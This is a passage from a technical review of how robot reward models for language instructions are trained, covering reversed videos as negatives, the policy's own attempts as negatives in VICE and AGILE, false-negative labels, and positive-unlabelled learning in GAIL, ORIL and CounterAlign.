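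A reversed pair of images is a correct negative only if running the action backwards undoes it. With "move the stapler", however, if the stapler slid from left to right, the reversed pair shows it going from right to left, which is also moving the stapler. Every reversed pair for that instruction is therefore wrongly labelled as a negative. Yet the robot succeeded at this task in half of its trials with reversed pairs and in none without them. The benefit probably came from the reversed pairs for other instructions, which encouraged the model to compare the two images instead of just recognising the objects in them.

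LOReL's data also contain 53 uses of "open and close the drawer" and "open and close the left drawer". If the robot did as described, the drawer is shut in both images, so the model gets nearly the same input as a positive example in the original order and as a negative example in reverse. The best score it can give based on the drawer's position is then 0.5.

In *Retro-Actions*, Price and Damen (2019) worked out how often this happens in Something-Something, a collection of 221,000 short videos of people handling everyday objects. They judged what each of its 174 types of action becomes when the video runs backwards.

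| Result of reversal | Types of action |
|---|---|
| The same action | 34 |
| Another action in the collection | 32 |
| A realistic action that the collection lacks | 28 |
| Something unrealistic | 80 |

Reversed videos from the first group would be wrongly labelled if they were used as negatives for their own instruction. Only the 60 types in the middle two groups would give negatives that are both correctly labelled and realistic. The proportions may well differ for robot tasks, since robots spend much of their time handling drawers and doors and picking things up.

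For those 60 types, a reversed video is also a genuine recording of the opposite action. Price and Damen showed people an ordinary video and a reversed one and asked which was the better example of an action. For all but two of the 66 types they considered reversible, people showed no clear preference for the ordinary video. The researchers trained a classifier that learned 16 of the actions only from reversed videos of other actions. Its accuracy was 46.6%, compared with 49.5% when it had real examples.

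Robot researchers already use reversed recordings as positives when they train policies. *RESTA* (2026) reverses demonstrations of one task to get demonstrations of the opposite task, and replaces each action with one that moves the robot to the next position in the reversed order. *Green-VLA* (2026) does something similar, but only for tasks that are physically reversible.

The same reversed recording could serve as a negative for "open the drawer" and a positive for "close the drawer" when training a reward model. On LOReL's desk, this would have added examples of closing the drawer, which people rarely provided. It would also keep the model from treating every sign of reversal as evidence of a mismatch, because reversed videos would appear in both classes.

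### Actions that cannot run backwards

Reversal is easy to spot in many of the 80 unrealistic types. A dropped object rises from the floor, or a crumpled sheet of paper smooths itself out. A model can reject such a video for breaking the laws of physics without checking whether the video satisfies the instruction.

Robot recordings have subtler examples. *Time Reversal Symmetry for Efficient Robotic Manipulations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a door that a robot can close with a push but can open only by grasping the handle and pulling. In a reversed video of the push, the door swings open as the hand backs away, though the hand isn't holding it. LOReL largely avoids this problem because it gets only two images, and a shut door followed by an open one looks normal however the door moved.

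ReWiND also captures the motion. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that rewinding can produce impossible sequences, but argue that these should do no harm because the model will never have to score one when it trains a policy. That is true of the scores for those sequences, but the sequences still give the model an easy way to lower its loss during its own training, and what it learns from them may be of little use on real failures. Liang and colleagues also point out in their survey that a real drop looks different from a reversed pick-up because it unfolds forwards in time.

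### Pauses, detours and retries

In both the forward and reversed parts of a rewound video, each frame's target depends on when it occurred in the original recording. Suppose that in a 20-frame video, the operator rests for ten frames with the gripper on the handle. The target rises by 0.5 during the pause, and falls by 0.5 if the video is rewound across it, although nothing in the scene changes. In a faster demonstration, the same image has a single, different target.

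The mismatch grows with the length of the task. In T-shirt folding, the time it takes to flatten the shirt varies so much that, as Chen and colleagues report, the same flattened shirt can have a target anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Their remedy is to have people mark where each stage begins and ends. A stage then covers a fixed range of progress, set by its average share of the time across all demonstrations:

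$$y_t=P_{k-1}+\bar\alpha_k\,\tau_t$$

Here ᾱₖ is the average share of time spent in stage k, Pₖ₋₁ is the total share of the stages before it, and τₜ runs from 0 to 1 within the stage. If reaching for the handle takes 40% of the time on average, the moment the gripper closes on it always has a target of 0.4. A pause in the middle of a stage still raises the target.

Detours are a harder problem because the true progress falls and then recovers. In *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied demonstrations in which the operator makes a mistake and tries again. They tested whether reward models score the moment of the retry below the moments before and after it. A score that always rises with time would put the retry below the later moment, but never below the earlier one.

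Robometer scored the earlier moment higher in only 9% of comparisons and the later one higher in 83%. Liang and colleagues trained it partly on comparisons in which the losing video was made by rewinding, but this exposure to backward motion did not teach the model to recognise these small, real setbacks.

ReTVL, the model Qin and colleagues propose, scored the earlier moment higher in 74% of comparisons. People mark the start of each correction in its training data, and a comparison loss teaches it that value dips there. The time-based targets do not apply to the frames around each mark. ReTVL learned this ordering from 30 marked recordings of each test task, so its result is less surprising than the failure of the others. A policy that used ReTVL's values to weight demonstrations opened a drawer in 60% of 20 trials, compared with 10% for plain imitation.

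Other recent models train on video with repeated or reordered frames. World Value Models, which Liang and colleagues describe in their survey, train on chunks of video whose frames are kept, repeated or reversed, so the target can stay level as well as fall. *RynnValue* (2026) shuffles the frames in half of its training sequences. The other half mostly move forwards but sometimes step back.

Neither Robometer nor RynnValue reliably detects lost progress in the survey's benchmark of real robot attempts. Robometer detected 26% of the losses. RynnValue's smaller version detected 51%, but only 15% of the losses it predicted were real. Robometer detected more than half of the losses in which the robot had completed part of a task and then undone it, as when a shelf it had filled fell over. A rewound video looks more like these losses than like a slightly misplaced grasp.

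### Success before the recording ends

Time-based targets also assume that the task is complete only in the last frame. In the ten-frame example, the drawer is fully open by frame 7 and the arm then moves away, yet frame 7 has a target of 0.7. If the procedure rewinds only the last three frames to imitate a near-success, the edited video ends on frame 7. The drawer stays fully open throughout the rewound section, so the instruction is still satisfied.

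This error can be worse in a yes-or-no classifier. Suppose half of its training videos are full recordings labelled as matching, and the other half are the same recordings cut at frame 8 and labelled as non-matching. The drawer is open at the end of both, so the classifier can't tell them apart by the drawer alone, and the best score it can give each video is 0.5. To separate them, it has to use the position of the arm, and it learns that success means moving the arm away. A robot that opens the drawer and keeps hold of the handle would then get a low reward even though it followed the instruction.

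LOReL takes the opposite approach and labels every image in the last quarter of a recording as a success. This avoids marking successful late frames as negatives, but if the drawer opens only in the final moments, images in which it is still shut get positive labels. Nair and colleagues accepted that risk, and the looser labels worked better overall. When they used only the first and last images as positives, average success on the real robot fell from 66% to 32%.

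The loose labels also gave the model far more positive pairs to learn from, so the gain may come more from the quantity of data than from better labels near the end. They did not help on every task. The stapler task succeeded in seven of ten trials without them and five of ten with them.

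## The policy's own attempts as negatives, and what happens when one succeeds

A robot in training produces real failures, such as a slip of the gripper, which a rewound video only imitates. Each attempt is already paired with the command the robot was trying to carry out, so it can be used as a negative example without editing or labelling. This assumes that the attempt failed, which is nearly always true at first but becomes less likely as the robot learns.

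### Why the policy's mistakes make good negatives

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) argued for these negatives in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, using a system called VICE, which doesn't involve language. A user supplies examples of a finished task, such as images of a block at its target, and a classifier learns to recognise success. They raised two objections to the simplest approach, which is to collect some negatives in advance, train the classifier once and use its output as the reward. It is unclear which negatives to collect, and a policy trained on the reward can learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

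VICE collects its negatives during training by repeating three steps:

1. The policy acts, and the system records the states it visits.
2. The classifier trains to tell the success examples from these states.
3. The policy trains on the updated reward.

Once the policy starts to use a trick that fools the classifier, such as blocking the camera's view of the block, those attempts become negatives and the classifier scores the trick lower.

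Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, point out that a fixed set of negatives could prevent such exploitation only if it covered every state the robot might reach. Negatives taken from rollouts need to cover only the states the robot visits. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *MURAL*, call the policy's own states the correct source of negatives for this kind of classifier. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, trained RoboReward on a prepared dataset before using it to train a robot, so its negatives did not include the exploits this robot might discover.

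Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a classifier whose negatives came from a random policy. The table shows the final distance from the goal in each task, averaged over five trials. The last column is for a policy that received a true signal of success.

| Task | Random-policy negatives | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a point through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Walk a four-legged "ant" to a target | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
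| Push an object with a robot arm | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The ant started three metres from its target and hardly got any closer with random-policy negatives. A random policy rarely gets far, so its states include few of the situations a better policy will reach. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the negatives, because VICE's classifier also accounts for how likely the policy was to choose each action. VICE beat the true signal on two tasks, probably because its score rises gradually as the robot approaches the goal, while the true signal stays at zero until the robot arrives.

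### AGILE in a grid world

AGILE uses the policy's attempts in much the same way, but with instructions. In the first version of their paper, *Learning to Follow Language Instructions with Adversarial Reward Induction* (2018), Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues tested it in GridLU, a five-by-five grid whose cells can hold circles, triangles and squares in three colours. The agent moves like a cursor, one cell at a time, and can pick up a block and put it down elsewhere.

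The first task, GridLU-Relations, has 990 instructions. One is to put a red circle north of a blue square, which here means in the cell immediately above it. The researchers used a program that checks this to measure AGILE's mistakes, but AGILE learned only from examples. Each example pairs an instruction with an image of a goal state, meaning one that satisfies the instruction.

These examples are the positives. The negatives come from a buffer that holds the latest 100,000 pairs of instruction and state from the policy's attempts. The reward model D trains on the two sets with the cross-entropy loss, while the policy maximises

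$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\big[D(s_t,l)>0.5\big]$$

plus a small bonus for varied actions. The term in square brackets is AGILE's reward of 1 for a score above 0.5, and the discount factor γ makes early rewards worth more than late ones.

The best strategy is therefore to reach a goal state quickly and stay there. Each attempt lasts 30 steps. If the agent puts the circle in place at step 10 and leaves it there, the last 21 states satisfy the instruction, and all 21 enter the buffer as negatives. The buffer holds only about 3,300 attempts, so the early, less successful ones soon drop out, and successes make up a larger share of the negatives.

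### How many successes it takes to cancel the reward

Bahdanau and colleagues warn that these false-negative labels can hurt training, but they don't calculate how many it takes. A simplified calculation, not in their paper, starts from the formula for the best possible score, p⁺/(p⁺ + p⁻). If q is the share of goal states in the buffer, and the policy reaches different goal states in the same proportions as in the examples, then p⁻ = qp⁺ and the best score is 1/(1 + q). Even with q at 90%, this is 0.53, so every goal state still earns a reward.

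But a policy may reach some goal states much more often than others. Suppose the agent is standing on the red circle in 20% of the examples and in 80% of the policy's successes, because the policy stops moving once it has put the circle down. Among goal states, this arrangement is then c = 4 times as common for the policy as in the examples, and its best score is

$$D^*=\frac{p^+}{p^+ + cq\,p^+}=\frac{1}{1+cq}$$

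When cq reaches 1, the score falls to 0.5 and the reward disappears. For c = 4, this happens once goal states make up 25% of the buffer. Goal states in which the agent stands elsewhere have c = 0.25 and still score 0.94. The policy loses its reward for a correct result and can get it back by stepping off the circle, which the instruction never asked for. The same problem arises when an instruction comes up more often in the policy's attempts than in the examples, because the mismatch raises c for all of that instruction's goal states.

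*Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) similarly warns that, in adversarial imitation generally, a policy forced to copy its teacher too closely may act in ways that don't suit its current situation.

### Discarding the most convincing samples

AGILE's remedy is to leave out the samples that look most like successes. The anticipated negative rate, ρ, is the share of the policy's samples that AGILE keeps as negatives. With ρ = 25% and a batch size of 256, each update of the reward model works as follows:

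1. Draw 128 examples as positives.
2. Draw 512 pairs from the buffer.
3. Score the 512 pairs with the current reward model and rank them.
4. Discard the 384 pairs with the highest scores.
5. Train on the 128 positives and the remaining 128 negatives.

The paper's pseudocode gives a different number for the second step. It divides the batch size by 2(1 − ρ), which yields 171 pairs and leaves only 43 after the discarding, but the next line requires 128. Dividing by 2ρ gives the right number, so the formula is probably a misprint.

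If the model ranks every goal state above every other state, the filter removes all the goal states as long as q is at most 1 − ρ. If q is larger, some of them stay in the negatives, starting with the lowest-scoring ones. In the example, these are the states in which the agent stands on the circle, and they lose their reward once they make up 20% of the negatives. The table shows when this happens for three values of ρ, again assuming a perfect ranking.

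| ρ | Filter removes every goal state up to | Standing on the circle loses its reward at |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no filter) | – | q = 25% |
| 50% | q = 50% | q = 60% |
| 25% | q = 75% | q = 80% |

An agent that always finishes at step 10 has a q of 70%. It would keep its reward with ρ = 25% and lose it with ρ = 50%.

### How well AGILE worked

The results roughly follow this pattern. With ρ = 25%, the agent reached a success rate of 99.5% on GridLU-Relations and remained stable through 500 million training steps. With larger ρ, it learned faster at first, but its performance began to decline after 100 to 200 million steps. In preliminary tests with no discarding, the reward model clearly had trouble learning the right reward.

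For comparison, an agent trained on the true reward and also trained to predict rewards reached 99.9%. AGILE needed about 130,000 examples for its best results and reached roughly 60% with 8,000. It did as well on instructions held out of training as on those it was trained on.

The filter also makes the reward model easier to reuse, because the scores of goal states can stay high instead of settling at 0.5 as they do in GAIL. Bahdanau and colleagues tested reuse by making red squares impossible to move. Success on instructions that mention a red square fell from 98% to 52%, and further training with the frozen reward model raised it to 69.3%. This recovery was only partial, since almost all the instructions could still be carried out.

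With ρ = 25%, the reward model's accuracy peaked at 99.5%. False-negative rewards stayed below 3%, but false-positive rewards started much higher, at 20% to 50% during the first 20 million steps, depending on ρ. False positives kept increasing for what the paper calls "insufficiently small values" of ρ, presumably meaning values that were too large, since the model's accuracy also declined at larger ρ.

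The calculation above predicts that real successes lose their reward, not that false positives increase. The policy may stop visiting goal states that are no longer rewarded and search for other states that score above 0.5, some of which will be failures. Alternatively, the contradictory labels may push the reward model to rely on incidental details of the example images, which can also appear in failures. The reported error rates are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

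### Early mistakes may help the policy

Bahdanau and colleagues suspect that the early false positives helped, because the agent could earn rewards easily at first and the standard rose as the reward model improved. This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that false positives do more harm than false negatives. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) reports the same finding, but it tested the two errors by flipping rewards at a set rate. AGILE's errors changed as it learned, and errors that later training corrects may do less damage than ones that persist.

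A reward model that makes no early mistakes can also be a problem, as Li and colleagues show with a maze. The agent starts in one corner, and all the success examples are in the opposite corner. A well-trained classifier perfectly separates these examples from the places the agent has visited. It gives all the visited places a reward near zero, so the agent can't tell from the reward which way to go.

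Their remedy is to consider both possible labels for each state. They fit the classifier once with the state added as a success and once with it added as a failure. If p₁ is the probability that the first version gives to "success" and p₀ the probability that the second gives to "failure", the reward is

$$r(s)=\frac{p_1}{p_1+p_0}$$

Suppose a classifier treats every state separately. If the policy has visited a state n times and the state appears in no success example, its reward is 1/(n + 2). The reward is 0.5 for a new state and 0.1 after eight visits, so the agent has a reason to explore. A neural network also generalises between similar states, which can make the reward rise as states get closer to the goal. Fitting two classifiers for every state would take too long, so MURAL trains a network to adapt quickly to each added label.

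AGILE's filter may have a similar effect by accident. Early in training, the samples it discards are mostly failures that the reward model scores relatively highly. Because they don't become negatives, their scores can stay high enough to give the agent some reward.

### What the filter gets wrong

The filter treats high-scoring attempts alike, whether the agent succeeded or exploited an error in the reward model. Suppose the policy finds a trick that scores 0.9 without satisfying the instruction, and the trick and the real successes together make up 60% of the buffer. With ρ = 25%, the filter discards them all. The trick's score then falls only if the reward model learns something relevant from easier failures. In VICE, a trick that works becomes a negative, which is part of what makes the policy's attempts useful, and the filter loses some of that benefit.

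AGILE discards the most correct negatives at the start of training, when almost every attempt fails and nearly all the negative labels are right. With ρ = 25% it discards three quarters of the negatives, which may be why it learned more slowly at first than with larger values. Later, ρ may become too large, because the share of goal states rises as the policy improves but ρ stays fixed.

Bahdanau and colleagues recommend tuning ρ for each task. Tuning requires a reliable measure of success, which the reward model is supposed to replace. They had a checking program for GridLU-Relations but deliberately didn't write one for a second task, GridLU-Arrangements, where they kept most of the settings from the first. The instructions in GridLU-Arrangements named shapes to build from four blocks, such as a line or a circle, and 100,000 examples represented about 390 million possible goal states.

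The researchers trained ten pairs of policy and reward model and chose the pair in which the policy earned the most reward from its own model. People judged 200 attempts and found that 58% had succeeded. The success rate was 92% when only the four blocks were on the grid and 24% when four blocks of another colour were added. In the harder episodes, the agent usually moved towards the right shape but got stuck among the other blocks, so the reward model was probably not the main problem. Still, choosing a pair by its own reward is risky, because a policy that exploits its reward model's errors also earns a high reward.

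### Asking a person about the highest scores

Singh and colleagues use the high-scoring samples that AGILE would discard. At regular intervals, their robot shows the user the highest-scoring state since the last question and asks whether it is a success. The aim is to catch false positives, which by definition have high scores. They found that asking about the states the classifier was least sure of worked less well.

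If the user says yes, the image joins the positives, while a no changes nothing because VICE already uses every visited state as a negative. The researchers tested asking the user these questions, with and without VICE, on a real robot arm, starting from 80 images of success for each task. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Classifier trained once | Classifier with questions | VICE | VICE with questions |
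|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The questions and the policy's own states each helped, but only the combination succeeded at all three tasks. It needed 25 answers from the user for the mug, 50 for the cloth and 75 for the book, during one and a half to four hours of practice. For the mug, the user labelled about 0.4% of the steps.

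However, each robot learned only one task. A robot that had to follow hundreds of commands might need questions answered about many of them. The published procedure also leaves confirmed successes in the buffer of negatives, so the new positives only partly offset the false labels.

### Keeping successes out of the negatives

Another way to limit successes in the buffer is to end each attempt soon after the agent succeeds. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) does this for a simulated arm that handles coloured cubes, and calls it actor early stopping. In the GridLU example, an agent that finishes at step 10 adds 21 goal states to the buffer if the attempt runs for 30 steps, but only one if the attempt ends at step 10. The share of goal states drops from 70% to 10%.

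The decision to stop still depends on the discriminator's estimate of success. Results were clearly better when the researchers used the true task reward instead, so errors in the estimate limit the method.

Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured how much harm successful attempts do when they are used as negatives. Their agents follow instructions in BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent sees only the seven-by-seven block of cells in front of it. The discriminator takes the whole attempt as input, which it needs for instructions such as "put the green ball next to the red key", and the policy receives one reward at the end.

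For their diagnostic test, the researchers used BabyAI's true reward to remove every successful attempt from the negatives, but the agent never received that reward. The table gives success rates with the smallest set of demonstrations, about 2,000 to 5,500 depending on the task.

| Task | Plain imitation | All attempts as negatives | Successes removed | Swapped instructions and "done" detector |
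|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 67.3% | 52.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Pick up an object in a given place | 65.2% | 60.4% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| Put one object next to another | 26.8% | 26.9% | 66.7% | 98.2% |

With all of the policy's attempts as negatives, adversarial training did no better than plain imitation on any of the three tasks. Removing the successful attempts from the negatives made a large difference, even though only the discriminator's data changed. The problem isn't specific to language, since removing the successes also raised the success rate from 78.5% to 99.7% on a task that always had the same instruction.

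A true reward isn't available in practice, so Żołna and colleagues propose the method in the last column, which pairs each of the policy's attempts with a different instruction chosen at random. An agent that reached the yellow key has almost certainly failed to go to the blue ball, so the negative label is usually right however good the policy becomes.

After the swap, the discriminator no longer gets the policy's failures paired with the instruction the policy was trying to follow. Some pairs are also too easy to reject, as with swaps between recordings. The researchers therefore add a second discriminator, the "done" detector, which learns to tell complete demonstrations from ones cut short. Its negatives keep their original instructions, and they stay valid as the policy improves because they all end before the demonstrator finishes.

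The same study tested whether including the policy's attempts still helps once their instructions are swapped. One version swapped the instructions of the policy's attempts, and another left those attempts out and swapped only the instructions of the demonstrations. Without the "done" detector, the first version did better on the picking-up task at all three dataset sizes, with 89.5% against 72.5% on the smallest and 99.5% against 94.6% on the largest. On the task of putting one object next to another, the two were almost equal on the smallest set, but on the largest the first reached 99.1% and the second 53.1%.

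Żołna and colleagues suggest that the policy learned to exploit a discriminator trained only on demonstrations. The "done" detector raised the result from 53.1% to 99.6%, largely closing the gap. Other negatives can therefore partly substitute for the policy's attempts. Żołna and colleagues call AGILE's filter a heuristic but don't include it in the comparison, so it is unclear whether the filter or the detector works better.

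### Describing what the policy actually did

In Zhou and Small's experiments, an agent moves through photographs of real buildings by following written directions that average 29 words. They train a second model on the demonstrations to write directions for a given route. Each route the agent takes becomes a negative when paired with the directions the agent received, and a positive when paired with the directions the second model writes for that route.

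Suppose the agent is told to go to the bedroom and ends up in the kitchen. The route is a negative for the bedroom directions and a positive for new directions to the kitchen. Both pairs contain the same route, so the discriminator can tell them apart only by their words. This resembles the near-miss instructions, except that here the original instruction is the false one.

The method works only if the generated directions appear on both sides. The table shows the average success rate over eight runs in buildings from the training data. An attempt counts as a success if the agent stops within three metres of the goal.

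| Use of generated directions | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 44.9% |
| For the agent's routes, as positives only | 42.7% |
| Also for the demonstrations, so that the agent practises on some of them | 50.4% |
| The agent also practises on directions written for its earlier routes | 53.0% |

In the second row, every generated instruction is a positive, and Zhou and Small found that the discriminator gave these instructions high rewards whatever the agent did. NegCLIP has the opposite problem because its rewritten captions are always negatives. When the policy also learned from its old routes paired with generated instructions, it trained directly on the inflated rewards, and success dropped to 10.1%. In the third row, the agent attempts some of the generated instructions itself, so those instructions also appear among the negatives.

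Generated directions were even more useful in new buildings, where the agent had neither demonstrations nor written directions. Zhou and Small explored these buildings with a policy that ignores instructions, generated directions for its routes, and treated the paired routes and directions as demonstrations. Further training on them raised the success rate from 35.7% to 49.1%.

Zhou and Small also tested a version of AGILE, which succeeded in 23.1% of attempts in familiar buildings, compared with 44.5% for plain imitation. They suggest that its all-or-nothing rewards were too rare for such long routes. Their description of this version doesn't mention discarding high-scoring samples, so the lack of that filter may also have lowered the success rate.

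Relabelling doesn't remove the original fault. If the agent reaches the bedroom, its route paired with the directions it followed is still labelled negative. The second model will probably write similar directions for the same route, and that pair is labelled positive. The discriminator then gets opposite labels for the same route with two instructions that mean nearly the same thing. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) avoids this contradiction by treating the policy's attempts as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures.

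## Treating doubtful negatives as unlabelled

Suppose 30 of a policy's last 100 attempts to open the left drawer succeeded, but nobody knows which 30. AGILE's filter discards the highest-scoring attempts as likely successes. Positive-unlabelled learning keeps all 100 attempts without deciding which succeeded. It needs only the share of successes and a set of successful demonstrations. It uses these to estimate the successes' part of the loss, then subtracts that from the loss over all 100 attempts to get the failures' part.

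### Recovering the loss on the failures

Let q again be the share of successes among the policy's attempts. If the policy's successes look like the demonstrations, the attempts are a mixture of the two distributions:

$$p^{U}(b,l)=q\,p^{+}(b,l)+(1-q)\,p^{F}(b,l)$$

Here U stands for the unlabelled attempts and F for the failures among them. The same equation holds for the average of any quantity, including the loss −log(1 − R) that a classifier pays on a negative. Moving the successes to the other side gives

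$$(1-q)\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\big[-\log(1-R)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{U}\big[-\log(1-R)\big]-q\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[-\log(1-R)\big]$$

Everything on the right comes from data that the researchers have. Adding the usual term for positives gives the complete loss:

$$L_{\text{PU}}=q\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[-\log R\big]+\mathbb{E}_{U}\big[-\log(1-R)\big]-q\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[-\log(1-R)\big]$$

Suppose a model gives 0.9 to every success, whether demonstrated or the policy's own, and 0.1 to every failure. If all 100 attempts count as negatives, the 30 successes add 0.69 to the average loss and the 70 failures add 0.07, so about 90% of this term penalises the model for correct scores. The correction subtracts 0.3 × 2.30, or 0.69, and leaves the 0.07 from the failures.

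The corrected loss also changes what the score means. The score that minimises this loss is qp⁺/p^U, the probability R that an attempt that looks like this one succeeded. The plain loss, with equal weight on the two classes, leads to a score of R/(R + q) instead. With q = 0.3, the plain loss gives an attempt that certainly succeeded a score of 0.77. It gives an attempt with a 40% chance of success 0.57, which is enough for a reward under AGILE's threshold of 0.5. The corrected loss gives these two attempts 1 and 0.40.

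But both formulas rank all attempts in the same order, so with unlimited data, a system that used only the ranking would gain nothing from the correction. The correction can improve the ranking only by changing how a network behaves on limited data, where the subtraction causes its own problems.

### Why the loss can fall below zero

A large network can memorise its demonstrations. It then scores them high and everything else low, including the policy's successes. The table compares such a model with the sound one above, still with q = 0.3.

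| | Sound model | Memorising model |
|---|---|---|
| Score for demonstrations | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Score for the policy's 30 successes | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Score for the policy's 70 failures | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Plain loss, all attempts as negatives | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Corrected loss | 0.11 | −0.55 |
| Corrected loss with a floor of zero | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Like the plain loss, the corrected loss favours memorising. The subtraction is valid only if the policy's successes score as highly as the demonstrations. When they score lower, the formula subtracts 0.69 from a sum that doesn't include it. The estimated loss on the failures then becomes negative, which a real loss cannot be, and falls without limit as the demonstrations' scores approach 1.

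Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, put a floor under that estimate:

$$\tilde L_{\text{PU}}=q\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[-\log R\big]+\max\Big(0,\;\mathbb{E}_{U}\big[-\log(1-R)\big]-q\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[-\log(1-R)\big]\Big)$$

As the last row of the table shows, the floor alone doesn't make the memorising model lose. The training procedure matters more. Whenever the difference inside the brackets falls below a set tolerance on a batch, the next step raises it instead of lowering it. This raises the scores of unlabelled attempts and lowers those of the demonstrations, until about a share q of the attempts score like demonstrations. Which attempts do so depends on which ones the network treats as similar to the demonstrations, and nothing in the loss determines this.

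Kiryo and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, with 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled ones. Without the floor, the training loss fell below zero while the loss on new digits rose. Adding the floor gave a lower final loss on new digits than leaving it out or training a classifier on 100 positives and 50 true negatives. In larger tests on four datasets, the floor again fixed the overfitting.

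### Guessing the share too low or too high

The formula requires a value for q, which is usually unknown and has to be guessed. If the guess, η, is below q, the best score for a clear success is η/q instead of 1. With 30 real successes in 100, a guess of 0.2 gives them a score of 0.67. A guess of 0.1 gives them 0.33, which is too low to earn any reward under AGILE's threshold. Both scores are worse than the 0.77 they got from the plain loss.

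A guess that is too high creates false-positive rewards. With η = 0.5, training pushes about 50 attempts to score like demonstrations, even though only 30 attempts succeeded. It can reach 50 by giving 20 failures, most likely the near-misses, the score of a success.

Small errors in the share may not matter much. Kiryo and colleagues tested their method with shares from 20% below the true value to 20% above it. On the digits, every error made the results worse, and low guesses did more harm than high ones. On the other three datasets, a guess 10% too high worked as well as the true value or slightly better, probably because a larger η keeps the network further from memorising. A policy in training is a harder case, since its success rate can go from almost 0% to almost 100%.

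The assumption that the policy's successes look like the demonstrations can also fail. In *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) point out that labelled positives are often the easiest to obtain or the most obviously positive. Suppose every demonstrator pulls the drawer by its handle, but 15 of the policy's 30 successes pull it by the edge. The subtraction removes only handle openings, so the best score for an edge opening is 0 even if η is exactly right. Bekker and colleagues correct for this bias by modelling how likely each kind of positive is to be labelled, which here would require knowing how demonstrators choose their methods.

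### The first uses in reward learning

*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, by Xu and Denil, applied the non-negative loss to GAIL in 2019, treating the policy's attempts as unlabelled data. They tested their discriminator on a simulated walker and on a simulated arm that had to lift a toy banana or stack one cube on another. The discriminator takes no instruction, so each policy learned a single task.

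Both versions of GAIL learned to walk. On the lifting task, the positive-unlabelled version learned faster than a heavily regularised GAIL and came close to the expert. On the stacking task, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million steps, and the positive-unlabelled version finished well ahead but short of the best possible performance.

The most direct evidence comes from demonstrations that Xu and Denil kept out of training. As the lifting policy improved, GAIL's discriminator still accepted the demonstrations it had trained on but rejected more and more of the held-out ones, as it would if it had memorised the training set. The positive-unlabelled discriminator accepted all the demonstrations, including the held-out ones. Both discriminators correctly rejected a set of held-out failures.

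Xu and Denil kept η at 0.5 throughout training, although they note that it should rise as the policy improves. The discriminator treated everything as a failure when η was low and as a success when it was high, and 0.5 worked best. By the end of training, the discriminator also classified close to half of the policy's states as successes. The loss pushes this share towards η whatever the true share is, although Xu and Denil present the result as a correct estimate.

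The same loss can also protect a reward model trained on human-style scores. The states with known scores are then the positives, the policy's states are unlabelled, and the system gives the predicted reward only where the discriminator classifies a state as similar to the scored ones. In one test, an ordinary reward model kept giving high rewards after the arm had dropped the banana, because the gripper was out of the camera's view. With the discriminator added, the rewards stopped as soon as the gripper left the view.

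ORIL applies the idea to stored data, with no new robot attempts during training. In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) train a reward model on a few demonstrations and thousands of unlabelled episodes, score all the data with it, and then train a policy using the scores. Their published loss uses the subtraction without the floor. To limit memorising, they randomly distort the images and train the reward model on only half of the unlabelled episodes.

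The correction helped on most of their four simulated arm tasks. Without it, the average return (at most 400) fell from 214 to 173 for sliding and from 257 to 232 for stacking a banana. Policies trained on the true reward reached 312 and 300. Żołna and colleagues also fixed η at 0.5. They put the share of successful episodes at about 25%, but their demonstration counts imply 32% to 60%, so it is hard to tell how wrong 0.5 was. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) likewise found that its method did much worse in some settings without positive-unlabelled learning.

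Like Xu and Denil's system, ORIL is not conditioned on language. Conditioning on instructions would make η harder to choose, because one policy can succeed at "open the drawer" 90% of the time and at "stack the cubes" 5% of the time. Setting η to 0.5 for both tasks would cap the score for an opened drawer at 0.56 and raise the scores of failed stacks.

### CounterAlign: three kinds of swap

*CounterAlign*, which Kondoh, Ota and colleagues released in August 2026, uses positive-unlabelled learning with instructions. It starts from only successful demonstrations and improves π0.5, a robot policy that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Its reward model takes an instruction, the current observation and a short sequence of planned movements as input, and scores the planned movements rather than their outcome.

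The reward comes from two discriminators. The first resembles GAIL's: its positives are the demonstrators' movements, and its negatives are the movements that the policy proposes for the same stored observations and instructions. The second learns whether movement and instruction belong together, from three kinds of altered demonstration:

- **Swapped instruction:** the observation and movement stay, and the instruction comes from another recording. The label is negative.
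- **Swapped movement:** the observation and instruction stay, and the movement comes from another recording. The label is negative.
- **Joint swap:** only the observation stays. The instruction and the movement both come from another instruction's recordings. There is no label.

A joint swap could produce a movement that carries out the new instruction or one that fails. Suppose the observation shows the desk before the robot opens a drawer, and the swap supplies the instruction "move the stapler" and a movement that once pushed the stapler. The movement will work if the stapler is in the same place as it was then, but the gripper will miss if the stapler is ten centimetres to the left. Kondoh and colleagues choose instructions from similar-looking scenes and movements that began from a similar arm position, so that many of these pairs are plausible.

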